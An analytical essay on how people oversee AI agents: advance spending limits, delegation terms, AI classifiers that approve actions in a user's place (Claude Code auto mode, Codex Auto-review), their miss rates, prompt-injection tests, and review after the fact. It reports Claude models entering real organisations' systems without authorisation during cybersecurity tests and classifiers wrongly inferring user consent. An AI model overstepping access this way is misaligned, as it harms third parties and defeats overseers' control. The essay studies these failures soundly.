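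Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each agent needs its supervisor for 12 minutes in every hour, at unpredictable moments. Five agents would fill her whole hour, but even with fewer, two or more would often need her at once. When one agent needs her, the chance that another does too is 20 per cent if she supervises two agents and 49 per cent if she supervises four.

Better screens help with only part of this. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and highlights those that need attention. They tested it with 16 developers in 20-minute coding sessions. With the dashboard, participants completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3. But participants did not report significantly more control over the agents or success in redirecting them. A company that judged the dashboard by output would probably give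 each supervisor another agent, although nothing in the results suggests that she could stop it more effectively.

The right number of agents per person also depends on how much of their work people must review, which can differ even between systems of similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 400 tasks a day, that is about 157 reviews for the first system and 118 for the second.

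Whatever the number, not intervening now counts as approval. Baum and Laux observe that a supervisor who watches an action and decides not to intervene has still done something useful, because she would have stopped a bad one. To tell whether she made that decision or was absent, the company would have to record what she looked at.

The company could make the agent pause whenever no supervisor is signed in, so that absence no longer counts as consent. It could also require the supervisor to respond to a prompt every few minutes. Neither measure would show that she had looked at the £48,000 payment before the time to stop it ran out.

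## The case for delegating authority within limits set in advance

A spending limit works whether or not anyone is watching. If the head of accounts limits an AI agent to £5,000 per payment and the bank enforces it, a £48,000 payment will fail even at three in the morning. She doesn't have to see the payment, because she made the decision when she set the limit. Payments below the limit don't have to wait for her approval.

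### Control that ends at launch

Wood (2026), a philosopher who works on military ethics, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can have meaningful control even over weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. In Wood's view, they exercise it by setting the parameters of use in advance, restricting where and when the weapon operates, and tying each deployment to a definite human decision.

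His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can rule out some outcomes before launch. She can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers are at home. She can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, or load a list of markings that it must never strike. The hardware sets limits too, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

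Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, control requires a person only in the policy loop. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that can do it, every strike on such a vehicle follows from the soldier's decision. Armies already accept this reasoning for long-range artillery and anti-tank mines. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks would also rule out missile defences, which often have to fire without waiting for a person.

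Wood even ranks prior limits above some approval gates. An officer who approves every target an AI system recommends is no longer deciding anything, even though the system can't fire without him. The commander with the anti-tank weapon had to think about the place, the bystanders and the weapon's weaknesses before she launched it. But this compares a thoughtful commander with a thoughtless officer, and people can also set limits thoughtlessly. Wood accepts that control depends on competence. He also assumes good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and expects responsible users to restrict the weapon to a small area and a short time.

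In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues against relying on real-time human override, which he calls "structurally fragile". Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. The operator has to judge it by its movements, the timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress. Every such decision also balances the risk of missing a threat against the risk of harming civilians, and he wants the armed forces to set that balance beforehand instead of leaving it to each operator. US weapons policy is compatible with his view, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying when people must exercise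 it.

Santoro's critics reply that combat is too varied for any model. He argues, without offering measurements, that a situation too strange for a model with extensive training data would probably defeat a tired operator as well. That may be true, but an operator who doesn't understand what she sees can hold fire, whereas a system will do so only if its designers provided for it. Santoro would also keep people on duty during operations to watch for signs that the whole system is failing and to step in when it does.

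Other military writers have proposed ways to put a commander's decisions into the system beforehand. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that it is too late by the time an AI system asks a person to approve a particular strike. Writing in Breaking Defense, they propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weightings that the machine can process. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would write before deploying an autonomous weapon.

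An armed force can use different kinds of human control in different situations. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes three policies from Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science. Under "boxed autonomy" a person confines the system to an operational box, under "supervised autonomy" people watch it throughout, and under "denied autonomy" a person controls every critical event. Amoroso and Tamburrini later suggested if-then rules for choosing the kind of control based on the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

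### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an older argument for how a person can be responsible for an act that happened in their absence. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the autonomous system as part of that process and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

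The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. That means its behavior would have changed to match if the reasons or the facts had been different. Good results alone are not enough. In one of their examples, an image classifier learns to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it would label a husky in the snow a wolf, because it relies on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

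Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Neither condition requires a person to be present at the act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time, so they disagree with some scholars who insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" before each attack. Both conditions can therefore be met even when nobody could have refused the act.

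Suppose a bakery's purchasing manager has an agent that buys butter on a wholesale exchange, where accepting an offer immediately creates a binding contract. She lets it pay at most £6 a kilo, because above that price baking something else is more profitable, and buy only unsalted butter, because her recipes need it. At 2:10 a.m., while she is asleep, the agent accepts an offer of 250 kilos at £5.80. The purchase tracks her reasons, because the agent would have let the offer pass if her ceiling had been £5.50 or the butter had been salted. It also traces back to her, because she tested the agent herself, understands that it can't judge freshness, and accepts responsibility for what it buys. But even if she had been awake, no message could have reached her before the contract was binding. She could have refused this purchase only by setting different limits beforehand or by not giving the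 agent this authority.

Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt the legal scholar Roorda's claim that autonomous weapons stay under control if commanders follow existing NATO targeting procedures. A commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, the software's resistance to tampering and the chance of civilians in the area, among other things. They also describe how meaningful human control can be absent even when everyone means well. The programmers know the machine's limitations but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that such control requires.

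### What a delegation has to specify

Baum and Laux develop their idea of anticipatory correction for software agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides a delegation into four kinds of content: the purposes the agent should pursue, the boundaries of its authority, the triggers that return a decision to a person, and the "considerations" it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case. A real delegation also needs figures and dates. The bakery manager's might look like this.

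| Term | What the manager specifies |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Butter for December's baking, not for resale |
| Goods, sellers and tools | Unsalted butter from six named sellers; access to the exchange but not to the bank account |
| Place | Delivery to the Leeds warehouse only |
| Duration | 1 to 14 December, at any hour |
| Spending | At most £6 a kilo, £1,500 an order, £3,000 a day and £12,000 in all |
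| Considerations | A day without butter is better than butter that spoils |
| Return to the manager | The price moves by more than 10 per cent in a day, a seller's details change, or stock exceeds two weeks' supply |
| Expiry | The authority lapses on 14 December unless she renews it, and unspent money does not carry over |
| Revocation | She or her deputy can cut off the agent's access within a minute, but accepted orders stand |

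With only the limit of £1,500 an order, an agent that placed ten orders a day for 14 days could spend £210,000 without breaking a rule. The overall limit reduces the most the agent could spend to £12,000.

The daily limit gives the manager time to react by capping what she can lose before she notices a fault. Suppose a fault makes the agent place a full-sized order every ten minutes, and she notices after two hours. The limit stops the agent at £3,000, whereas without it the agent would have spent the whole £12,000 by then. The drawback is that the limit also makes the agent pass up a bargain on a two-tonne order.

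These terms limit the agent only if some mechanism makes it respond to them. Baum and colleagues describe three: training that makes the agent responsive to the delegation, restrictions inside the agent's own software, and containment from outside. Limits on amounts, dates and names are easier to enforce than limits on purpose. The exchange can reject an order for £1,600, or one from a seventh seller, whatever the agent does. It can't check whether the butter is for December's baking, or whether the agent has given enough weight to waste. Compliance with those terms depends on the agent's own judgement, or on that of another AI system that decides what the manager authorised.

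That weakness matters because a series of permitted acts can add up to something the person would reject. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash in her diary. Over a week, though, most of the meetings it declines are with students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would never have agreed to that pattern, even though she might well have approved each refusal.

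Their remedy is a repeated cycle in which the person sets the terms, lets the agent work, reads the record for patterns and revises the terms. In this case, the record would show a commitment to her students that she had never thought to write down. The cycle takes regular attention, and Baum and colleagues warn that it can become paperwork that creates an illusion of control.

### When circumstances change after the decision

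On 5 December a supermarket cancels its Christmas order, and the bakery suddenly needs half as much butter. The agent keeps placing orders within the limits, though the manager would have refused every one of them. She authorised a class of purchases without judging the ones that now do harm, because on 1 December nothing was wrong with them.

Wood discusses a similar case, in which a smart thermostat keeps an office comfortable for its owner, who can change the setting only early in the morning. He wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. Wood says that the owner controlled the thermostat throughout but failed in his duty to think of the visitor. This seems right if the owner knew about the visit that morning. But if the colleague first told him about it by phone at noon, the owner had no reason to consider a visitor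 when he chose the setting, and by then he could no longer change it.

Wood replies more broadly that nobody fully controls outcomes. If the weapon in D-14 hits a bulldozer, the soldier still controlled it, because he knew of the risk and accepted it. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, but that lasts a few seconds at most, and a weapon or an agent may operate for much longer. If each hour carried a 1 per cent chance of a change that made the original decision wrong, the chance would be about 6 per cent over six hours, 21 per cent over a day and 97 per cent over two weeks. Wood accepts that precautions have to increase with the distance in space and time between release and effect. His argument therefore supports short, narrow delegations much better than long, open ones.

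He also uses "control" in a sense that does not require the ability to prevent harm. Someone who fires blindly into the air, he says, has meaningful control over the weapon and is using it with gross negligence. Prior limits can often suffice if the purpose of human control is to settle who is responsible, but if the purpose is to let somebody stop a wrong act, they work only for acts that the limits exclude. With Wood's weapons, the user can change the parameters until launch but cannot stop any of the strikes after that.

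Authority given to software is easier to take back. If somebody tells the bakery manager about the supermarket and she remembers that the agent is still buying, she can revoke its authority immediately. That stops all later orders, though not the ones the agent has already placed. She could also renew the authority every morning, which would take 14 decisions instead of one, but the agent would never be acting on a decision more than a day old. If she limited the authority to a single order at a time, she would be back to an approval gate and its delays.

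More rules help up to a point. The manager could, for example, tell the agent to stop buying if forecast sales fall by a fifth. But Baum and colleagues doubt that any list of rules can be complete, because a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. A rule that lets the AI secretary turn down unsolicited press requests may not suit a request from an old collaborator who also works as a journalist. A trigger for unfamiliar cases would catch this request only if the agent recognised it as unfamiliar.

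Baum and colleagues hold the person who set the limits answerable for resulting harm, even when the limits were reasonable. She owes those affected an explanation even if she did nothing wrong and deserves no blame, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. A student who missed a month of supervision could ask that person to explain, but the explanation would not make up for the lost month.

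### How limits loosen in use

The limits can also change, usually because they get in the way. Claude Code users can write "allow-rules", which approve certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) in advance, so the agent runs them without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created such a rule by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed everything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

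If these are percentages of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97 per cent of the people who wrote rules had set almost no limit. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

People are more careful when they write rules for an experiment than when they have to live with them. Yan's participants mostly chose to be asked, but they didn't face months of interruptions. A rule that is too tight interrupts its author several times a day, and each interruption is a reason to loosen it, but people rarely have a reason to tighten a loose rule until something goes wrong.

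Anthropic published these figures when it announced that an AI reviewer would replace most approval prompts by default, so it had a reason to stress how little protection users' own settings gave. The figures also don't show how many of these users ran the agent on an isolated machine, where a broad rule does less damage. Even so, they suggest that the limits people start with poorly predict the limits they will have after six months. The users' rules also named a tool, although the danger came from what the tool could do. The bakery manager would make the same mistake if she let the agent "use the exchange" without specifying goods or amounts. An expiry date would at least prompt her to review the terms, although she might renew them without reading them.

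### When the boundary is not where people think it is

A limit can also fail without anyone loosening it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find hidden information in a fictional setting that should have had no internet connection but had one because of a misconfiguration. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, and each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

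Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew about the open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July, after OpenAI disclosed a case of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three of the incidents, the earliest from April. It found the fourth, from January, in August. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

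A supervisor would have had hours to stop most of these runs, but nobody was watching closely enough to do so, presumably because the isolation was supposed to make close supervision unnecessary. Anthropic says that monitoring the tests as they ran, and checking every route to the internet beforehand, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The tracing condition also failed, because the people responsible for the tests were wrong about what the models could reach. Anthropic attributes this mistake to a misunderstanding with its partner.

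According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. They did not prohibit it from using the internet or specify which systems it was allowed to enter, so when it turned out to have access, no rule limited where it could go. When researchers replayed parts of one model's runs with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often.

In July, Anthropic saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models also dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most of the replays it carried on, so an agent's own restraint is a poor substitute for a working boundary. Anthropic's *Improving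 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions.

The bakery manager can avoid the simplest version of this mistake by testing the limits before she relies on them. She can try to place an order for £1,600 and another with a seventh seller, and check that the exchange rejects both. She should repeat the test whenever someone changes the software. She also needs a daily list from the exchange of the orders it accepted, because the agent's settings show only what it should be able to buy.

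## The case for letting an AI system approve in a person's place

The exchange that sells the bakery its butter can't tell whether an order is for December's baking or for resale. A second AI system can try to work this out by comparing each order with the manager's instructions, and it can hold back any that don't fit. Under such simulated approval, each order still needs approval, but software decides instead of a person.

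The strongest argument for an AI stand-in is that it can examine every action. The head of accounts can't properly examine all 400 of the day's actions, so she either skips some or hurries. A stand-in can check all 400 as fast as the agent proposes them, even at three in the morning, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic reports that when someone in its own offices asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The stand-in detected the mismatch and blocked the command.

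A company can also test an AI approver on thousands of dangerous cases and correct it for all users at once. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's AI approver with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

### Three kinds of stand-in

Anthropic's stand-in for the person is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. It uses what the user has said to judge whether she authorised the action.

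Another kind predicts what a person would approve, even if she hasn't said. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. His imaginary agent, Arthur, works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh never rates anything himself, so he can oversee many agents with little effort. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action after hours of thought, even if Hugh would rush the decision in practice. Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage in this design than in an agent that pursues a goal. For example, if Arthur predicted the ratings of an apathetic Hugh, he would work lazily but wouldn't work against Hugh.

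Christiano also showed how a correct prediction can lead to a bad choice. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has a 99 per cent chance of the top rating, so Arthur drives across. To prevent this, Hugh's ratings have to penalise a collapse far more heavily than excessive caution. Any stand-in that approves whatever its user would probably approve has the same problem, because a 99 per cent chance that the user would say yes may be enough for a £40 payment but not for one of £48,000.

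In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts only whether a user would let an agent have certain data. It matched users' own decisions 85.1 per cent of the time overall and 94.4 per cent of the time when it was confident, so about one confident prediction in 18 was wrong. Without a record of the user's earlier decisions, it was 66.9 per cent accurate.

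The third kind is a model of one person, which medical ethicists have proposed for patients who can no longer say what they want. Most American states let a surrogate, usually a relative, make the choice the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites studies in which surrogates correctly guessed patients' answers to hypothetical cases about 68 per cent of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent.

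The rule makes the same prediction for everyone in the same condition. Critics of such predictors objected that respect for a patient requires evidence about that patient. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a language model trained on one patient's emails, medical records and answers to questions about her values, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), and reported that another team's early prototype had reached an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, which is about as accurate as a relative.

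### How auto mode and Auto-review work

In March 2026, Anthropic launched an optional "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which a classifier approves actions in the user's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The classifier doesn't check file reads, or edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo later. It checks most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A fast check, set to block when in doubt, clears most actions, and a slower check reconsiders the ones it flags.

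When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer approval requests herself. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, auto mode resumes once she approves the pending action. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest.

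Handing the decision back to a person protects against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. It doesn't help when the classifier wrongly allows an action, because the person is never asked about it. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which removes some of the pauses in which a user might notice a mistake.

OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run commands but has no internet access. A separate agent reviews its requests to go outside. In the company's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven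 and stops to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have to answer all 720.

The Codex reviewer usually sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, and can look up missing facts. This makes it more likely to spot a factual mistake, but also exposes it to the agent's own account of events. Codex interrupts the work after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Both products count denials without considering how serious they are, so one blocked attempt to delete a database may not stop the agent.

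### What the stand-ins miss

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them, or about 40. Anthropic then tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and it missed 17 per cent, or about nine.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample is also limited to actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

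The rate partly reflects how much interruption Anthropic was willing to accept. The fast check on its own missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. If an agent took 400 ordinary actions a day, that would mean 34 wrong blocks. With the slower check added, the number would fall to one or two, but more of the overreaching actions would get through.

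In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

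The head of accounts might tell her agent to "settle up with the printers before the holiday" and then find that it has also paid an invoice she was disputing. If the agent had asked her first, she could simply have said no, whereas an AI system approving in her place would have to work out whether her instruction covered the disputed invoice.

The current documentation sets a stricter standard. To unblock a dangerous action, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless she also says which branch of the code she means. Her approval normally covers one action. If she says "don't push", the classifier blocks every push until she lifts the ban. However, it checks for bans by rereading the conversation each time, and the software shortens long conversations, so the ban is lost if the message containing it is removed. Anthropic advises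 users to write a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overreach, so it missed about one in ten. That isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because Anthropic's cases came from real work. Auto-review also approved 99.1 per cent of the real requests it reviewed. A person who approved that many would be suspected of rubber-stamping, and the rate alone shows only that the reviewer seldom blocks requests.

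Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which web pages or other outside content contained hostile instructions. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But most of that gap comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. With no reviewer, the average success rate was 0.09 per cent against the Claude models and 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review and its sandbox therefore cut the rate by more than two thirds, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

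### Auto mode compared with manual approval

Whether a 17 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on what people would have caught. In August, Anthropic published two comparisons, an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026. The analysis used sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A seriousness score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

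Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so auto mode could have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, perhaps because longer sessions contain more that looks odd. Then 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions would be about six harmful sessions, and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto mode sessions would be about seven.

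Users also chose their mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. Some of the "manual" users had probably written allow-rules that approved most commands in advance, in which case part of the harm came from actions that nobody reviewed. But auto mode is meant for long tasks, and longer sessions have more opportunities for harm, so counting harm per action might favour auto mode more strongly. The comparison makes it plausible that auto mode is safer than approval as people practise it, but it doesn't show whether auto mode is safer than a person who reads every request.

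Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that most of its other apps would also default to auto mode on those plans within a week. According to the current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

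### Why a predicted yes is not a decision

Predicting a person's approval is different from her exercising authority, and this objection applies even to a perfectly accurate stand-in. Suppose the head of accounts has approved the printers' invoices every month for three years. At lunch, a colleague tells her that the printers have gone bankrupt and that somebody else is collecting their money. The stand-in approves the next payment while she is still at lunch, because every record supports it. She would have refused because of what her colleague told her, which wasn't in any system. She might also have refused without any new facts, because she had decided to find a cheaper printer. Her decision on the day counts at an approval gate, and it doesn't have to be consistent with her past decisions.

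She also did not decide to make this payment. If it is logged as "approved", her manager may assume that she looked at it, but software only estimated what she would have said.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper on decisions for sick children, divides the medical version of this reasoning into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the answer should settle the matter. Better predictors help with the factual question but can't establish the moral claim. In medicine, the claim has a good deal of support because nobody can ask the patient. It has less support when the head of accounts is at lunch and a payment can wait an hour, because the company could ask her instead of predicting her answer.

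Earp and colleagues point out that no prediction about an incapacitated patient can ever be confirmed with certainty, even if she recovers, since her illness may have changed what she wants. Predictions are easier to check in the case of software agents, because the head of accounts can review what the stand-in approved yesterday and say where it misjudged what she wanted, although by then the payments have been made.

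The agent and its approver may also make the same mistakes, a danger that Reid and colleagues describe in groups of AI agents. Auto mode normally has one Claude model checking another, but if the usual classifier is unavailable, Claude Code may use the same model that is doing the work. A classifier built like Anthropic's would have a more basic problem with the £48,000 payment, because it doesn't see the contents of files and so couldn't compare the payment with the invoice. It would see that the user had asked the agent to pay her suppliers, and that the agent was paying one. A reviewer like OpenAI's could read the invoice, but it might misread the same smudged figure.

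### Whether choosing a stand-in amounts to delegation

Defenders of simulated approval can answer that the person chose the stand-in and can dismiss it. Earp and colleagues make this argument about patients who care how others work out their wishes and who might object to a prediction based on their social media posts. If the predictor is voluntary, such patients can decline it, and using it becomes a form of self-determination. Similarly, a developer who switches on auto mode has decided how to handle approvals, and she can return to manual approval by pressing two keys.

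If that is right, simulated approval is a kind of delegation, and we can test it against the bakery manager's delegation. She chose to delegate, knew what she was handing over, and could take it back.

Developers who switched on auto mode in March passed the first part of this test. Since August, many users have started in auto mode by default. Claude Code shows them a notice the first time, and people who had already set another mode as their default keep it unless they agree to change. A user who dismisses the notice unread has agreed to auto mode only nominally, as people do when they accept a website's terms and conditions without reading them.

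It is harder for a user of auto mode to know what she has handed over. The manager's limits fit in a short table of prices, sellers and dates, while auto mode's list of blocked actions has dozens of entries, many of them technical. A user can read and edit the list, but new versions of the software add to it, so the system approving actions in November differs somewhat from the one she accepted in the summer. The manager also knows that the exchange will reject an order for £1,600, whatever the agent's reasoning, whereas a user relying on a classifier knows only what it is supposed to block.

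Auto mode handles revocation well. If the user switches to manual approval while a check is pending, Claude Code discards any verdict that manual mode wouldn't have needed and asks her instead. Like the bakery manager, she can't refuse actions that have already run.

With Auto-review, the reviewer that stands in for the user may also answer to someone else. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy says that users may not override that kind of denial. A company can set this policy for all its staff. That may be sensible, but a reviewer that can reject an action the user has actually approved is enforcing her employer's rules as well as predicting what she would approve.

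Simulated approval can therefore be delegation if the user knowingly chose it and understands roughly where it fails. She has then authorised a way of deciding, as a manager does when she lets a deputy sign in her absence. But unlike a deputy, who can explain himself and take the blame for a bad signature, software can't take the blame, so the user and the company that supplied the software remain answerable for payments the user never saw.

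Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode for everything and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action. Anthropic tested its own product, benefits when customers let agents run for longer, and advertises that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more sets of code changes. These are reasons for caution about the favourable comparisons, but the warning is more credible because it runs against Anthropic's interest.

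Users can follow this advice and still use the stand-in, because Claude Code lets them write rules that require a person's approval for particular commands even in auto mode. The head of accounts could let a stand-in approve draft letters and approve every payment above £500 herself. Christiano similarly recommended that Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even when he is confident he knows what Hugh wants, because he could be wrong.

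## The case for reviewing actions afterwards

The main argument for delayed review is that the reviewer often knows more later and can decide without hurrying. If the head of accounts reviews Monday's payment on Friday, the supplier may have sent a statement by then, or a colleague may have found a second copy of the invoice, and nobody is waiting for her answer. If she can still get the money back, a careful decision on Friday may do more good than a hurried one on Monday.

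A reviewer can check a random sample of actions instead of every one. An agent that takes 400 actions a day takes 2,000 in a working week. If 2 per cent are wrong, a random sample of 150 will contain three errors on average, and has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. At three minutes per action, reviewing the sample takes seven and a half hours, compared with 100 hours for the whole week's actions. Seeing the errors together may also reveal a shared cause, such as one supplier's invoice layout, whereas someone who approves payments one at a time may treat each error as an isolated slip. However, any particular wrong payment has only a 7.5 per cent chance of being in the sample.

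Appeals bring in facts that reviewers can't find by sampling the agent's records, because the people affected know things the organisation doesn't. An Australian tribunal reviewing a government decision makes a fresh decision, and can use evidence the original official never had. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes such rulings as independent expert feedback, which should improve an agency's later decisions as well as settle the case.

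Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, compares compulsory human review to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, wants reviewers who are competent, independent of the AI's output and able to change the outcome, but he sees no need for them to act before most decisions take effect. He worries about AI repeating the same error at scale, and he thinks testing, live monitoring and automatic shut-offs control that better than a person checking every decision. He makes an exception for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. In a 2025 resolution that Palmer quotes, the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data-protection authorities, took the opposing view that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful "if recourse is only available after the impacts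 of a decision are experienced".

### Four things called review

People use the word "review" for at least four different things. Take the £48,000 payment that should have been £4,800.

| Kind of review | What happens to the £48,000 |
|---|---|
| Inspection before release | The money is still in the account, and the head of accounts cancels the payment |
| Reversal | The supplier has the money and sends back the excess |
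| Compensation | The excess is lost, and an insurer or the software's vendor covers it |
| Correction of future behaviour | The excess is lost, but the agent reads the next invoice correctly |

She can refuse the payment only if she inspects it before release. Reversing it later can achieve nearly the same result if the supplier is honest and solvent, but it depends on his cooperation. Correcting future behaviour may be worth more to the company than recovering one payment, since it prevents every later error of the same kind, but it doesn't help anyone who has already lost money.

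### What can be undone

Reversing an operation doesn't always reverse its consequences, and some actions, such as killing a person, can't be reversed at all. If an agent deletes a file and somebody restores it before anyone looks for it, no harm remains. But if the file was a patient's allergy record and a doctor needed it while it was missing, restoring it comes too late. A company can take leaked data off a website but can't retrieve the copies that strangers have made. A hospital can rebook a missed treatment, but the disease may have progressed in the meantime.

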